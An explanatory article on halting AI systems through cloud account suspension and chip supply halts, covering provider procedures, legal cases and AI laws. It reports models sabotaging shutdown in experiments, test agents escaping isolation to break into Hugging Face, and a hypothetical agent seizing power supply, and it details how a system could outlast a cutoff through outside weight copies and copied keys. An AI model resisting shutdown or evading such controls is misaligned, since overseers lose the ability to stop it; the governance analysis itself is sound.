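# Cloud account termination and chip supply halts as ways to stop an AI system

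## How AI systems get their computing power, and who can cut it off

Cloud account termination and chip supply halts are two ways to stop an artificial intelligence (AI) system by taking away the computers it runs on. In a cloud account termination, a cloud provider (a firm that rents out computers) closes the account the system runs under. In a chip supply halt, the makers of AI chips stop selling them, or stop providing the parts, repairs and support that keep them working. Cloud providers already cut off customers who break their terms, and governments already restrict chip exports to rival states. The newer idea is to use both measures against an AI system that is doing harm, including in a loss of control, where a system operates outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible.

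### Models, weights and accelerators

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is, in practice, a file of numbers called weights. During training, a computer feeds the model a vast body of examples, compares each output with the desired one, and repeatedly adjusts the weights a little to narrow the gap. Inference is the later use of the finished model, when a computer uses the weights to answer someone's question. Anyone who has the file and enough suitable chips can run the model without the original developer's consent or knowledge.

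Training and running an AI model both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. Accelerators are processors built to do the many small calculations this involves at the same time. The most common are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first made for video games. Google makes its own accelerators, called tensor processing units (TPUs). *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) puts the advantage of accelerators over ordinary processors at several orders of magnitude.

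Large AI developers use enormous amounts of computing power, usually called compute. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, puts OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 at about 1.7 million H100 equivalents (the H100 is an Nvidia accelerator used as a unit of comparison). Research and training took roughly half of OpenAI's compute that year, and inference, which means running trained models, took the other half. Taking compute away from training prevents the next model from being built, but the current model keeps working because it acts through inference, and a single copy runs on far fewer chips than its training needed.

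### From chip designer to AI developer

An accelerator passes through many firms before an AI developer can use it. Nvidia, the leading supplier, and its rival AMD are "fabless" companies, which design chips and pay foundries to make them. For advanced chips, the foundry is nearly always TSMC of Taiwan. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* cites a 2024 statement by TSMC's leadership that 99% of the world's AI accelerators use its technology. TSMC depends on ASML, a Dutch firm and the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Three memory makers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, supply the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory into one part.

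Server builders such as Dell and Supermicro mount the accelerators in racks with networking, power and cooling equipment. The racks go into a data centre, whose owner provides the building, electricity and network connections. A cloud provider runs the machines and rents them out. The largest providers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers; smaller firms that mainly rent out accelerators, such as CoreWeave, are called GPU clouds. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic are at the end of the chain, training models and selling their use. Programs use Nvidia's chips through CUDA, the company's own software environment, which the OECD describes as in essence the industry standard.

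One firm can both design chips and run the cloud service that uses them. Google develops TPUs, Amazon develops Trainium and Microsoft develops Maia (*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, 2026), and all three use the chips in their own cloud services. Google would therefore still have accelerators if Nvidia refused to supply it, but a refusal by TSMC would affect nearly everyone.

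The steps also differ in how many firms would have to act together. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, scores them with a concentration index that sums the squares of the firms' percentage shares, so a lone supplier scores 10,000. Extreme-ultraviolet lithography scores about 10,000, advanced packaging 8,100, high-bandwidth memory 4,174 and cloud infrastructure 1,410, the lowest of the scored steps. The cloud figure is only a rough guide because it is not specific to AI, and Carpinelli and colleagues note that the hyperscalers do not report AI revenue separately. Still, a supply halt needs the agreement of very few firms, while a customer who loses one cloud account can try other sellers.

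### Renting, colocation and ownership

A developer can rent accelerators, run its own in leased data centre space, or own both the accelerators and the data centre. Who can cut off its computing power depends on which it chooses.

Cloud customers pay by the GPU-hour or sign a longer contract with a minimum spend in return for dedicated capacity. The provider keeps control of the machines and the software that manages them, so it can lock a customer out without anyone's help. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) rated this kind of cutoff as highly feasible and already widely used. It judged that switching off one particular model among a customer's workloads would be much harder, because the provider would have to observe the customer's code or data directly.

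In colocation, the customer owns the servers and leases space for them in somebody else's data centre, which supplies power, cooling and a network connection. The landlord can cut the power or the network connection. But it usually can't log in to the machines, and the customer can move them to another building with the weights still on the disks.

A firm that owns both its computers and the building that houses them has no landlord who could cut it off. It still depends on its electricity supplier, its network carrier and, in the longer term, its chip maker.

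Leading AI developers differ in whether they rent or own their hardware. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory use hardware owned by their parent companies. SpaceX, whose data centres serve its own developer SpaceXAI, now also rents capacity to Anthropic and Google. A handful of companies own most of the world's accelerators (five held 71% of the compute that Epoch AI tracked at the end of 2025), but ownership is changing. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026. Once a developer moves work onto its own chips, a cloud provider can no longer stop that work by closing the developer's account.

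A developer may also have no operational control over the compute that runs its model when a second firm sells the model inside its own products, as Microsoft does with OpenAI's, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Closing OpenAI's accounts would presumably not stop the copies that Microsoft runs for itself.

### The two levers

A cloud provider can immediately cut an AI system off from the machines it is using by suspending or terminating the account. Suspension blocks the account, but the provider can reverse it. Termination is permanent and leads to the deletion of the account's data.

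A halt to chip sales stops deliveries of new accelerators but doesn't affect those already in use. If the halt also covers parts, repairs and support, the number of working accelerators falls as machines fail and aren't repaired. Neither kind of halt has an immediate effect on an AI system running on healthy hardware.

The two methods also differ in how precisely they can be targeted. A cloud provider can close one customer's account without affecting the others. A chip maker can refuse to sell to a buyer, but it cannot control the chips that buyer already has, and a general halt affects every customer waiting for a delivery. Heim and colleagues favour working through compute providers partly because they consider it more flexible and specific than controls on physical chips.

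### Six places to halt a running agent

The AI systems that people most worry about stopping are agents, which carry out tasks on their own using tools such as email, browsers and payment accounts. An agent has two main parts, a model and a program that carries out the model's requests, and they usually run on different firms' servers. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study by a legal scholar at Bar-Ilan University, illustrates the division with a model that is asked to send an email. The model produces only a request, and a program with access to the mail account sends the email. That program is conventional software, and revoking its password, closing its account or cutting its connection will stop it, whatever the model produces.

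The main argument for cutting off an AI system's infrastructure is that this does not rely on the model's good behaviour. Telling models to accept shutdown has not worked reliably. In experiments that Perez recounts, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models and found that some sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs so they could finish a task, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Those scenarios were contrived, and Perez grants that models often suspect a test and that nobody has real-world rates. In a benchmark of realistic, benign scenarios, the rate of shutdown resistance was about 16%.

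Perez lists six places where someone can halt a running agent. The first four columns below follow that list, and the last column applies it to cloud account termination and chip supply halts.

| Site | What a halt there does | Where it fails | Who usually controls it | Which lever reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Stops new output | Instructions already issued may still go through | Model provider | Neither |
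| Interfaces to tools and services | Takes a tool away from the agent | The program may retry, use another tool or find another route | Deployer (whoever puts the agent to work) | Neither |
| The program's server | Stops the program | The program can start again elsewhere | Deployer or cloud operator | Account closure, if the server is rented |
| The model's servers | Stops the model answering requests | The program keeps running, with tool calls already issued | Model provider | Account closure, if the model provider rents |
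| The accelerators | Withholds the processors | Export controls govern acquisition, not operation | Chip maker or regulator | Supply halt, for new chips and upkeep; account closure, for rented chips |
| The power supply | Shuts down the equipment | Logs may suffer damage; effects elsewhere remain | Utility or data centre | Neither, though a colocation landlord can act here |

Suppose a company uses an AI agent for purchasing. The agent's program runs on a server the company rents from one cloud provider, and the model it calls runs on accelerators the model's developer rents from another. If the first provider closes the company's account, the program stops, but the model keeps serving other customers. Anyone with a copy of the program and its passwords can restart it on a new host. If the second provider closes the developer's account, the model stops working for every customer it served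 from those machines. The purchasing program keeps running, with orders already on their way to suppliers, and it can continue buying if its author set it up to use a rival developer's model as a fallback.

A model's developer can make the broadest stop of any single firm by withdrawing the model. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and restored access in stages up to July 1. The order was an export-control measure, and it shows that such controls can stop a running service when they cover access to a model. Export controls on chips leave the buyer's existing machines running.

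Perez does not claim that the six sites are exhaustive, and an incident in July 2026 showed that the communication channel between agents is another. During an internal OpenAI test, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation began exchanging messages through a shared store of software components, and about 700 of them went on to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion with its own defences without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Until then, Hugging Face could not have told any cloud provider whose account to close. A provider would also have found little guidance in legislation, because none of the AI laws and standards in force that Perez surveyed covers the servers, the accelerators or the power supply.

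Some of an agent's effects continue after it is stopped at any of the six sites. Messages stay in their recipients' inboxes. Orders and payments stand until someone reverses them, and altered records and database entries stay altered, including those in systems the deployer owns. Tasks the agent has already scheduled with other services may still run. Cutting the power may also destroy the logs of what the agent did, which would make repair harder. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent that allocates a country's energy diverts power to its own computation and takes down the desalination plants that supply most of the drinking water. Halting the agent does not restart the plants. Their capacity returns over days, and the population has no other supply in the meantime.

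## What closing a cloud account does to a running AI system

When a cloud provider closes an account, it stops the customer's machines early and deletes the customer's data last, often months later. An AI model running on those machines therefore soon stops responding, but its weights stay on the provider's disks until the data is deleted.

The three hyperscalers, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, publish help pages that describe how accounts are closed. The pages are mostly for customers who have left, have not paid a bill, have broken the rules, or have lost an account to hackers. None covers harmful AI systems, but the same rules apply to an AI system's machines and disks because they are ordinary cloud resources.

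### What stops, and in what order

The process starts later if the provider warns the customer first. Google Cloud normally tells the owner about a violation and suspends the account's resources if the owner doesn't fix it. In an emergency, Google may skip the warning. AWS's customer agreement lets it suspend some customers "immediately upon notice", according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms.

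The customer loses access first. People reach their cloud machines by signing in to a web page, and programs reach them through an application programming interface (API), usually with a secret key that identifies the customer. Under Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines*, users lose access to a suspended project, Google's name for a group of machines, storage and other resources that a customer manages together. On AWS, all API requests fail, according to a reply on the company's help forum (*Do AWS still charge if your account is suspended*). Azure customers keep some access in the "disabled" state, where they can't create, change or operate anything but can still read and delete what they have, according to Microsoft's *Azure subscription states*.

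After suspending an account, the cloud provider also refuses requests to rent new machines through it. An agent that holds the account's keys might otherwise respond to losing one server by renting another in the same account.

Running machines stop at about the same time. Google shuts down everything running in the project. Azure "deallocates" the customer's virtual machines (shares of a physical computer that each behave like a separate one), which frees the hardware for Microsoft to rent to someone else. A machine that shuts down loses the contents of its working memory, so a model breaks off in the middle of an answer, and a training run loses whatever it did since it last saved its progress.

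AWS is less clear about this step. Its help pages on suspension and closure don't give a time when running machines stop. According to the forum reply, AWS doesn't immediately "terminate" them, but AWS uses that word for permanent deletion and "stopped" for a machine that can start again, so the reply doesn't settle whether the machines keep running. *Have you ever wondered what happens to your AWS resources* describes an account that AWS suspended over unpaid bills, where a user found the virtual machines still there but the databases gone. If AWS did leave machines running for a while, an agent could keep working while its owner couldn't sign in to stop it.

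Closure may also not take effect everywhere at once. AWS warns that it can take several hours to reach all its services and regions (separate groups of data centres).

Azure also frees a machine's temporary network addresses when it stops the machine, so other programs can no longer find the agent at those addresses. Domain names last longer. After a customer closes an AWS account, AWS sends daily emails for up to five days before it suspends the account's domain.

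The provider then keeps the stored files but restricts what the customer can do with them. Google's customers can't access the files in a suspended project. On AWS, neither customers nor support staff can delete anything in a suspended account. On Azure, storage becomes read-only, which would let the customer download a model's weights and run them elsewhere.

When a customer leaves, Microsoft keeps the data in a limited account for 90 days so that the customer has time to take it out. This helps someone who is changing suppliers, but it would defeat the purpose of closing an account to stop a dangerous model. Microsoft's pages deal mainly with unpaid bills and cancellations, and the company may well lock out an abusive customer more completely.

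### How long the provider keeps the data

Everything up to this point can happen within minutes or hours. Deletion takes much longer, and the periods differ between providers.

Google waits the longest, marking a project for deletion after nine months of suspension and finishing the deletion about 30 days later. It deletes some resources much earlier in those 30 days, including files in Cloud Storage, its file-storage service and a likely place for a customer to keep weights.

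AWS gives a customer 30 days to get a suspended account reinstated and then closes it. The closure becomes permanent 60 days later, and AWS starts deleting the contents. A customer who closes an account voluntarily has 90 days to reopen it before deletion starts.

Microsoft waits 30 to 90 days after an Azure subscription is cancelled before permanently deleting its data, according to *Cancel and delete your Azure subscription*. Customers can delete the subscription themselves after seven days. Microsoft's general policy allows 90 days after the retention period to remove everything, including backups.

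| | Google Cloud | AWS | Microsoft Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running machines | Shut down | No stated time; one user found them stopped | Deallocated |
| Customer's access to stored files | None | None unless AWS reopens the account | Can read and delete |
| When deletion starts | After nine months of suspension | 90 days after suspension or voluntary closure | 30 to 90 days after cancellation |
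| Time to finish deletion | About 30 days, less for stored files | Not stated | Up to 90 days, including backups |
| Time to restore access | Reply to an appeal within two business days | Up to 24 hours after payment | Up to 24 hours after payment |

The long wait protects customers from losing everything over a mistake or a missed payment. It also means that a suspended AI system can start running again, sometimes without anyone deciding to restart it. Microsoft tells customers that most Azure resources resume automatically after reactivation. The University of Illinois' guide *Amazon Web Services (AWS), Closing an Account* tells the university's users that services running before a closure will resume if AWS reopens the account. If a company loses its account over an unpaid bill and then pays, its agent may be working again before anybody has checked what it was doing.

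### An example with everything in one account

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to answer customer emails. A single Google Cloud project holds the agent's program, a freely available model running on rented accelerators, the model's weights, and the passwords for the shop's email and payment services, which other companies run. The agent sets up a fake payment page in the project and starts sending customers links to it. Google detects the page and suspends the project.

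| When | Inside the project | Outside the project |
|---|---|---|
| Before the suspension | Google emails a warning to the owner, unless it treats the case as an emergency | The agent keeps sending emails |
| Within minutes | Sign-in and API requests fail; the program, the model and the fake page go offline | Emails stay in customers' inboxes, but their links no longer work |
| The same day | The owner gets an email explaining how to appeal, but can't open the project | The owner can cancel the agent's passwords with the email and payment companies |
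| About two business days after an appeal | Google replies, if it meets its own target | Anyone with copies of the program, weights and passwords can restart the agent on another host |
| If Google lifts the suspension | Machines, disks and network connections return, possibly hours apart | The agent can start sending emails again |
| If it doesn't, after nine to ten months | Google deletes the project | Copies of the weights elsewhere still work |

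The owner's most urgent job is to cancel the passwords. Suspension has stopped this copy of the agent from using them, but they still work, and the email and payment companies don't know that anything is wrong. If the only list of the agent's passwords was in the suspended project, the owner has to work out from memory or other records which companies to call.

On AWS the sequence would be similar, with deletion after about three months. Azure's rules for a disabled subscription would still let the owner read the stored files, which would help an investigation. But the owner, or anyone else with the right password, could also copy the weights.

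### A mistaken suspension in May 2026

On 19 May 2026, an automated process at Google Cloud wrongly suspended the main account of Railway, a company that hosts other firms' applications. *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026) is Railway's published log of what happened.

Railway's monitoring detected the first failures at 22:10 UTC. A minute later its dashboard was returning errors and customers couldn't log in. Engineers had found the cause by 22:19, though the report also gives 22:20 as the time of the suspension, so its times are not exact. Google restored access to the account at 22:29, but by then all of Railway's machines in the account had stopped, and Railway couldn't reach its disks.

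Each part then had to recover separately. The first disk came back at 23:09 and the last at 23:54. Machines started recovering at 01:30, and the network was working again at 01:38. Railway then restarted its customers' applications in stages to avoid overloading its own systems. GitHub, a site where programmers store code, slowed this down by limiting the large number of requests from Railway, which blocked some logins. Railway moved to monitoring the repaired system at 06:14. It had lost access to its account for about twenty minutes, and its service was down for about eight hours.

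The two companies disagree about whether Google gave any warning. According to TechRadar's *'We are livid and still trying to get all the details'* (2026), Google detected a surge of abuse, particularly cryptocurrency mining, across many accounts and warned the affected users. Railway says nobody contacted it first. TechRadar also cites a report that Railway spends eight figures a year on Google Cloud, so evidently even a large customer can lose its machines to an automated decision.

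The speed is encouraging for anyone who wants to stop an AI system this way, but a mistake can affect many people. Railway has more than three million users, and the outage reached all the applications it hosted. A provider that suspects an AI system of causing harm has to weigh that risk if the same account also serves innocent customers.

Some suspensions last much longer. In a 2026 thread on a Google forum, *Project suspended for 14+ days due to “abusive activity consistent with hijacking”*, one customer reported losing a project for more than a week despite replacing its keys, removing unauthorised resources and appealing. These customer reports are unverified, but they suggest that Google's two-day target isn't reliable.

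### When the parts are in different accounts

If an agent's program and its model run at different firms, closing one account leaves the other part working, as with the purchasing agent described earlier. The model's weights may be stored in a third place. A server normally loads them into its accelerators' memory when it starts, and can then answer requests without the stored file.

Closing only the account that holds the stored weights stops new servers from loading them from that account, but it doesn't stop servers already running elsewhere. On AWS, for example, a customer can let one account use files stored in another, and requests for those files should fail once the account storing them closes. A running server would be affected only when it restarted, and even then it could load the weights from its own disk if it had kept a copy there.

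Railway's outage had a similar delay. The suspension didn't stop customers' applications that ran on Railway's own hardware or at AWS, but the system that directed visitors to them depended on a list of routes that Railway kept at Google. Railway's network used saved copies of the list until they began to expire at 22:35. After that, visitors could no longer reach the applications, which were still running.

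An ordinary website is useless if nobody can reach it, but an agent can start its own connections to other services. If closing an account only cut off incoming connections to an agent hosted by another provider, the agent could presumably go on sending emails and placing orders.

The result also depends on what exactly the provider suspends. At Google:

- Suspending a project stops what is running in that project, and the customer's other projects continue.
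- Suspending a billing account stops everything in all the projects that it pays for.
- Suspending a person locks that person out, but it stops a project only if that person was its sole owner.

Google advises customers to give each project more than one owner so that they don't lose the project when one person's account has a problem. If a company follows this advice, an agent would keep running even if Google locked out the employee who set it up. To stop the agent, Google would need to suspend the project or the billing account.

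A company can also close its own accounts, but this isn't always quick. AWS lets large customers group accounts into an "organization" and limits how many they can close within 30 days. The limit is 10% of the accounts, though never fewer than 10 or more than 1,000. A company that had spread its agents over 50 accounts could close only 10 of them in that time. To close a stand-alone account, someone must sign in to the AWS website with the account's main login, because AWS doesn't accept these requests from programs. A company that still controls its accounts would do better to stop the machines directly and cancel the agent's keys, which would also let it keep access to its logs.

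### When the customer uses a hosted model

Many customers send requests to a hosted model instead of renting accelerators. A developer or cloud provider runs the model on its own machines and charges by use. The customer never receives the weights.

The provider can cut off such a customer just by refusing its key or sign-in. It doesn't need to stop any machines, and the model keeps serving everybody else. The customer can't move the model to another host because it never had a copy, but it may be able to buy access to the same model from another seller.

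Google's policy shows how narrow this kind of cutoff can be. On 28 November 2026 a developer posted that Google had suspended his account, and other developers began to worry that using Google's AI tools could make them lose their email and files. Google said that its systems for detecting hijacked accounts had suspended him by mistake and that the suspension had nothing to do with AI use. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Calls Google Account Suspensions a 'Four-Alarm Fire'* (2026) reported that the developer got his account back within hours.

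Google also said that when someone misuses its Gemini models or Antigravity, its AI programming tool, the company disables only the misused service, and only after a warning (Sharma, 2026, *A Google account ban just went viral*).

That reassures customers, but it leaves most of an agent's resources in place. An agent that misused Gemini would lose Gemini but could keep its Gmail address, its files and a server on Google Cloud. Its program could then call another company's model from that server. The warning would give the agent, or the person running it, time to prepare.

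Google can go further by disabling the whole Google account, which covers email, files and access to Google Cloud. It reserves this for violations of its terms, egregious policy violations and cases where the law requires it. Even then, machines on Google Cloud keep running if their project has another active owner.

### What survives

Closing an account affects only what the provider holds for that customer. Several things outlast it:

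- Copies of the weights at another provider, on the customer's own computers or with anyone who has downloaded them.
- Backups outside the account. Backups inside it last only until the provider deletes them.
- Passwords and keys for services that other companies run, until someone cancels them.
- Some subscriptions. AWS doesn't automatically cancel software subscriptions bought through its marketplace, and Azure customers must cancel most outside software subscriptions themselves.
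- Some logs. AWS's CloudTrail service, which records activity in an account, can keep delivering records after closure unless the customer has deleted the logging set-up first.
- Actions already taken, such as the emails and payments of an agent that was working until the suspension.

In May 2024, Google Cloud accidentally deleted the systems of UniSuper, a $124 billion Australian pension fund. Copying the data to more than one Google region did not protect it from the deletion. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024), the fund would have lost everything it stored on Google Cloud if it hadn't kept a backup with another company.

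An outside backup like the one UniSuper needed to recover from a mistaken deletion would also let an AI system survive a deliberate one. If a developer keeps the system's weights in several regions of one account, the provider can delete all of them, but a single copy at another firm is enough to restart the system.

Leaked keys can also make a suspension harder to end. When Google Cloud warns customers about stolen credentials, it tells them to cancel the credentials, delete any machines an intruder has set up, and then appeal. But a suspension can block the first two steps. In a 2026 forum thread, *GCP project suspended for resource hijacking*, a customer described being unable to reach the page for replacing leaked keys. The customer paid for a higher level of support to reach a person, and could replace the keys only after Google had restored access.

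If Google restored a project before its owner could replace the keys, an AI agent that had copied them to another machine could immediately use them again.

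## Who may cut off a cloud customer, and on what grounds

A cloud provider's right to cut off a customer comes mainly from the contract the customer accepted when opening the account. Governments have some power to order a cutoff, though AI laws add little to it. In practice, whether an AI system loses its rented machines depends on what the contract allows and whether the provider wants to act.

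### What the contract allows

Customers who open an ordinary account with Amazon's cloud business accept the AWS Customer Agreement, last updated on 1 June 2026. It allows the immediate suspension mentioned earlier, for all or part of a customer's service, if AWS reasonably determines that at least one of these is true:

- The customer's use poses a security risk to AWS or anyone else, could harm AWS's systems or other customers, could make AWS legally liable, or could be fraudulent.
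- The customer is in material breach of the agreement.
- The customer hasn't paid.
- The customer has gone bankrupt or stopped operating normally.

The first ground would cover most cases of an AI system doing harm. An agent that breaks into another company's computers is a security risk to a third party, and one that sets up a fake payment page is committing fraud. The word "could" means AWS doesn't have to wait for damage. The owner's intent doesn't matter either, because customers are responsible for everything that happens under their accounts, including things they never authorised.

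The agreement gives AWS weaker grounds to cut off a customer whose model seems dangerous but hasn't done anything yet. AWS would have to argue that merely running the model poses a security risk or could make AWS liable. Otherwise, it could end the contract without giving a reason, but that would be slow.

| What AWS does | When it may do it | Notice | Stored data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspends the account | Any of the four grounds above | None beyond telling the customer | Stays in the account |
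| Terminates for convenience | Any reason | At least 30 days | AWS keeps it for another 30 days, and a customer who has paid can retrieve it |
| Terminates for breach | The customer hasn't fixed a material breach | 30 days to fix it | No promise to keep it |
| Terminates immediately | The customer can't fix the problem behind a suspension, or hasn't within 30 days; AWS loses a supplier's technology; or the law or a government request calls for it | None beyond telling the customer | No promise to keep it |

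Like Microsoft's 90-day wait for departing customers, termination for convenience would give the customer time to collect the weights.

The last row includes "requests of governmental entities", which are weaker than orders. AWS promises to disclose a customer's content to a government only when the law or a binding order requires it, but it may close an account because an official asked. AWS is also free to refuse, and it would need to check who was asking. Perez warns that a system that obeys any plausible stop command is as easy to hijack as to halt, and the same is true of a company that closes accounts on request.

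AWS's customer agreement limits what AWS owes a customer if it makes a mistake. Suppose a company pays AWS $1 million a year for the servers that run its sales agent, and AWS wrongly suspends them for a week, which costs the company $5 million in sales. AWS doesn't have to pay for the lost sales or for the time the service was down. For any other loss, its liability is capped at what the company paid for those services in the previous 12 months, or about $1 million, except where the law doesn't allow a limit.

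### Parler, January 2021

Amazon's removal of Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, led to a court test of an earlier version of this contract. The facts below come from the *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2021).

Parler had hosted its service on AWS since 2018 and claimed 15 million accounts. AWS said it had repeatedly warned Parler about posts that encouraged violence. On 6 January 2021, supporters of President Trump attacked the US Capitol. Parler was then gaining users quickly and had a backlog of about 26,000 posts that, by its own account, potentially encouraged violence. On 9 January, AWS told Parler that it would suspend the account just before midnight on 10 January, and Parler went offline that night.

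Parler sued on 11 January and asked Judge Barbara Rothstein to make AWS restore the service while the case continued. It made three claims:

- AWS had conspired with Twitter to restrain competition. The judge found no evidence that the two companies had acted together, and AWS didn't even host Twitter's main service at the time.
- AWS had broken the contract by not allowing 30 days to fix the problem. The judge pointed to the next clause, which let AWS terminate at once if it had the right to suspend.
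- AWS had improperly interfered with Parler's business. The judge saw little sign of an improper purpose, and the evidence so far suggested that AWS had acted because Parler was in breach.

Parler also said that the suspension threatened it with extinction. Judge Rothstein accepted that such an injury might be irreparable, but Parler had admitted that money could compensate for much of the harm. She also rejected the idea that the public interest favoured forcing AWS to host violent content, and on 21 January she refused Parler's request.

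This ruling came before either side had gathered evidence from the other, and it did not dismiss Parler's claims. The contract has also changed since. In 2021, AWS could suspend or terminate a customer immediately for the same reasons, so the court didn't need to decide which AWS had done. Under the 2026 wording, AWS can still suspend immediately for a material breach, but it can terminate immediately only if the customer can't fix the problem or has had 30 days to do so. A customer in Parler's position today would have a better argument against immediate termination, but its argument against suspension, which is what matters for stopping a running AI system, would be about as weak as Parler's.

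Parler still had a bare-bones website on the day of the ruling, despite losing AWS, and it relied on a Russian-owned service (Rosenblatt, 2021, *Parler loses early legal battle*). Parler complained that Amazon's decision had made it toxic to other hosting companies, according to Public Citizen's *District Court Denies Request for Injunction Compelling Amazon to Host Parler*. If that is right, one large provider's refusal can deter others without any order. An AI developer looking for thousands of accelerators would have fewer places to go than Parler, because a simple web page needs very little computing power.

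### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit, 2025

Microsoft's dispute with a unit of Israel's defence ministry moved more slowly and ended in a narrower cutoff. On 6 August 2025, the Guardian and two Israeli and Palestinian news outlets jointly reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store and analyse intercepted civilian phone calls. Microsoft announced a review on 15 August. On 25 September, Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, told staff that the company had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to the unit (Smith, 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*).

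Microsoft switched off only certain subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services, while its review was still open, according to Crouse's *Microsoft Restricts Israel Defense Ministry's Azure Access After Surveillance Report* (2025). Smith said Microsoft had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report. Capacity's *Microsoft cuts cloud and AI services to Israeli military unit* (2025) noted that the company found this evidence without looking at the customer's content.

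The case shows that a provider may cut off even a government's armed forces. Smith justified this by saying that Microsoft is a company, not a government, and decides what it offers its customers. The case also shows how much a provider can miss. Microsoft acted seven weeks after a newspaper told it what a customer might be doing, and an AI agent could do a great deal of harm in that time.

The cutoff may not have ended the surveillance either. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to move the data to AWS, according to extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon responded to the newspaper's request for comment.

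### Why a provider may hold back

Parler was a small customer that was already embarrassing its host. A leading AI developer, by contrast, may be one of its provider's largest customers. Closing its account would end the developer's payments and could leave expensive machines idle until someone else rents them.

Cloud companies also own parts of the developers they host. Microsoft has a stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have stakes in Anthropic. A provider that shut down one of these developers would lower the value of its own investment. Microsoft also sells OpenAI's models to its own customers, so it shares in any problem with those models and would have a reason to try a less drastic fix before cutting OpenAI off.

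Fear of being sued probably matters less when AWS cuts off an ordinary customer, because its liability is limited. The biggest customers presumably negotiate contracts with stronger protections, and they could bring a more serious competition claim than Parler's. Google, for example, rents computers to Anthropic and OpenAI and makes AI models that compete with theirs. If it closed either account, people would ask whether it was protecting the public or its own products.

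A cutoff also hurts people who have done nothing wrong, as Railway's outage did. Parler users who had posted no threats lost their accounts along with those who had. If a hospital used an AI model to sort urgent cases and the cloud provider closed the developer's account, the hospital would lose that tool in the middle of a shift. The provider might not know that the hospital was using the model, since the hospital is the developer's customer.

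The provider may also lack good evidence. AWS promises not to access customers' content except to run the service or comply with the law. It can see how much computing power an account uses and whether other companies complain about attacks from that account. It can't easily tell an AI system that is out of control from one that is doing what its owner wants.

### Should the provider decide?

Providers can act much faster than courts. AWS cut Parler off about a day after announcing its decision, while Judge Rothstein took ten days to rule on Parler's urgent request. If AWS had needed a judge's permission first, Parler would have stayed online during those ten days. A delay that long would make the power to cut off customers nearly useless against an agent that was breaking into computers. Providers can also respond to harms legislators haven't anticipated, because grounds like "security risk"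 are broad.

Some critics worry that providers will cut off too many customers. A private company can put another one out of business based on its own reading of a contract it wrote, and the customer may have to wait for an appeal or go to court afterwards. Perez describes a similar problem with search engines. In 2014, the EU's highest court held that people could, in some circumstances, make Google remove links from searches for their names. The ruling was efficient because one company could limit access to material on many sites, but it left Google to weigh a person's privacy against the public's interest in the information.

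Others worry that providers will cut off too few customers, which is the more serious objection for dangerous AI systems. The contract allows AWS to suspend an account but never requires it to. The providers with the most valuable AI customers have the strongest reasons to wait for better evidence. Provider discretion is therefore most reliable when the harm is obvious and the customer is small, such as a fraudster running an agent on a few rented machines, and least reliable when the customer is a leading developer and the evidence is disputed.

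### What governments can order

Courts can order companies to help stop online harm. They have granted emergency orders against botnets (networks of hijacked computers), including Waledac in 2010 and Coreflood in 2011. But investigators first have to find the machines that control the network, and the harm can continue while they do that and apply for an order.

Perez looked for more direct powers in forty "instruments" that govern AI, meaning laws, treaties, technical standards and company policies. He counted an instrument as having a binding stop requirement if it did any of three things:

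- gave a public authority the power to order a halt
- obliged a company to carry one out
- required a system to have a built-in way of being stopped

Only seven of the forty did. They are the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese regulations, two Korean laws and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence.

Of the seven laws, only the EU Act, one of the Korean laws and the Vietnamese law provide a way to stop a system while it is running.

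- **European Union:** The company using a high-risk system must suspend it if it has reason to think the system is dangerous, but no public authority can press the stop button that the Act requires. The European Commission can make the developer of a general-purpose model withdraw it, and can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.
- **Korea:** The head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, unless the recipient has a good reason to refuse. Perez doubts that this would work in an emergency, because so many agencies share the power and no organisation exists to coordinate them.
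- **Vietnam:** Government agencies can require the suspension or recall of a system after a serious incident.
- **China:** Regulators can order a company to suspend a service. The rules are mostly about controlling information.
- **California:** Developers must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has altered the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated.

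In the EU Act, "provider" means the company that offers the AI system. A cloud company that only rents out the machines isn't a provider in that sense, and the duty to stop doesn't fall on it.

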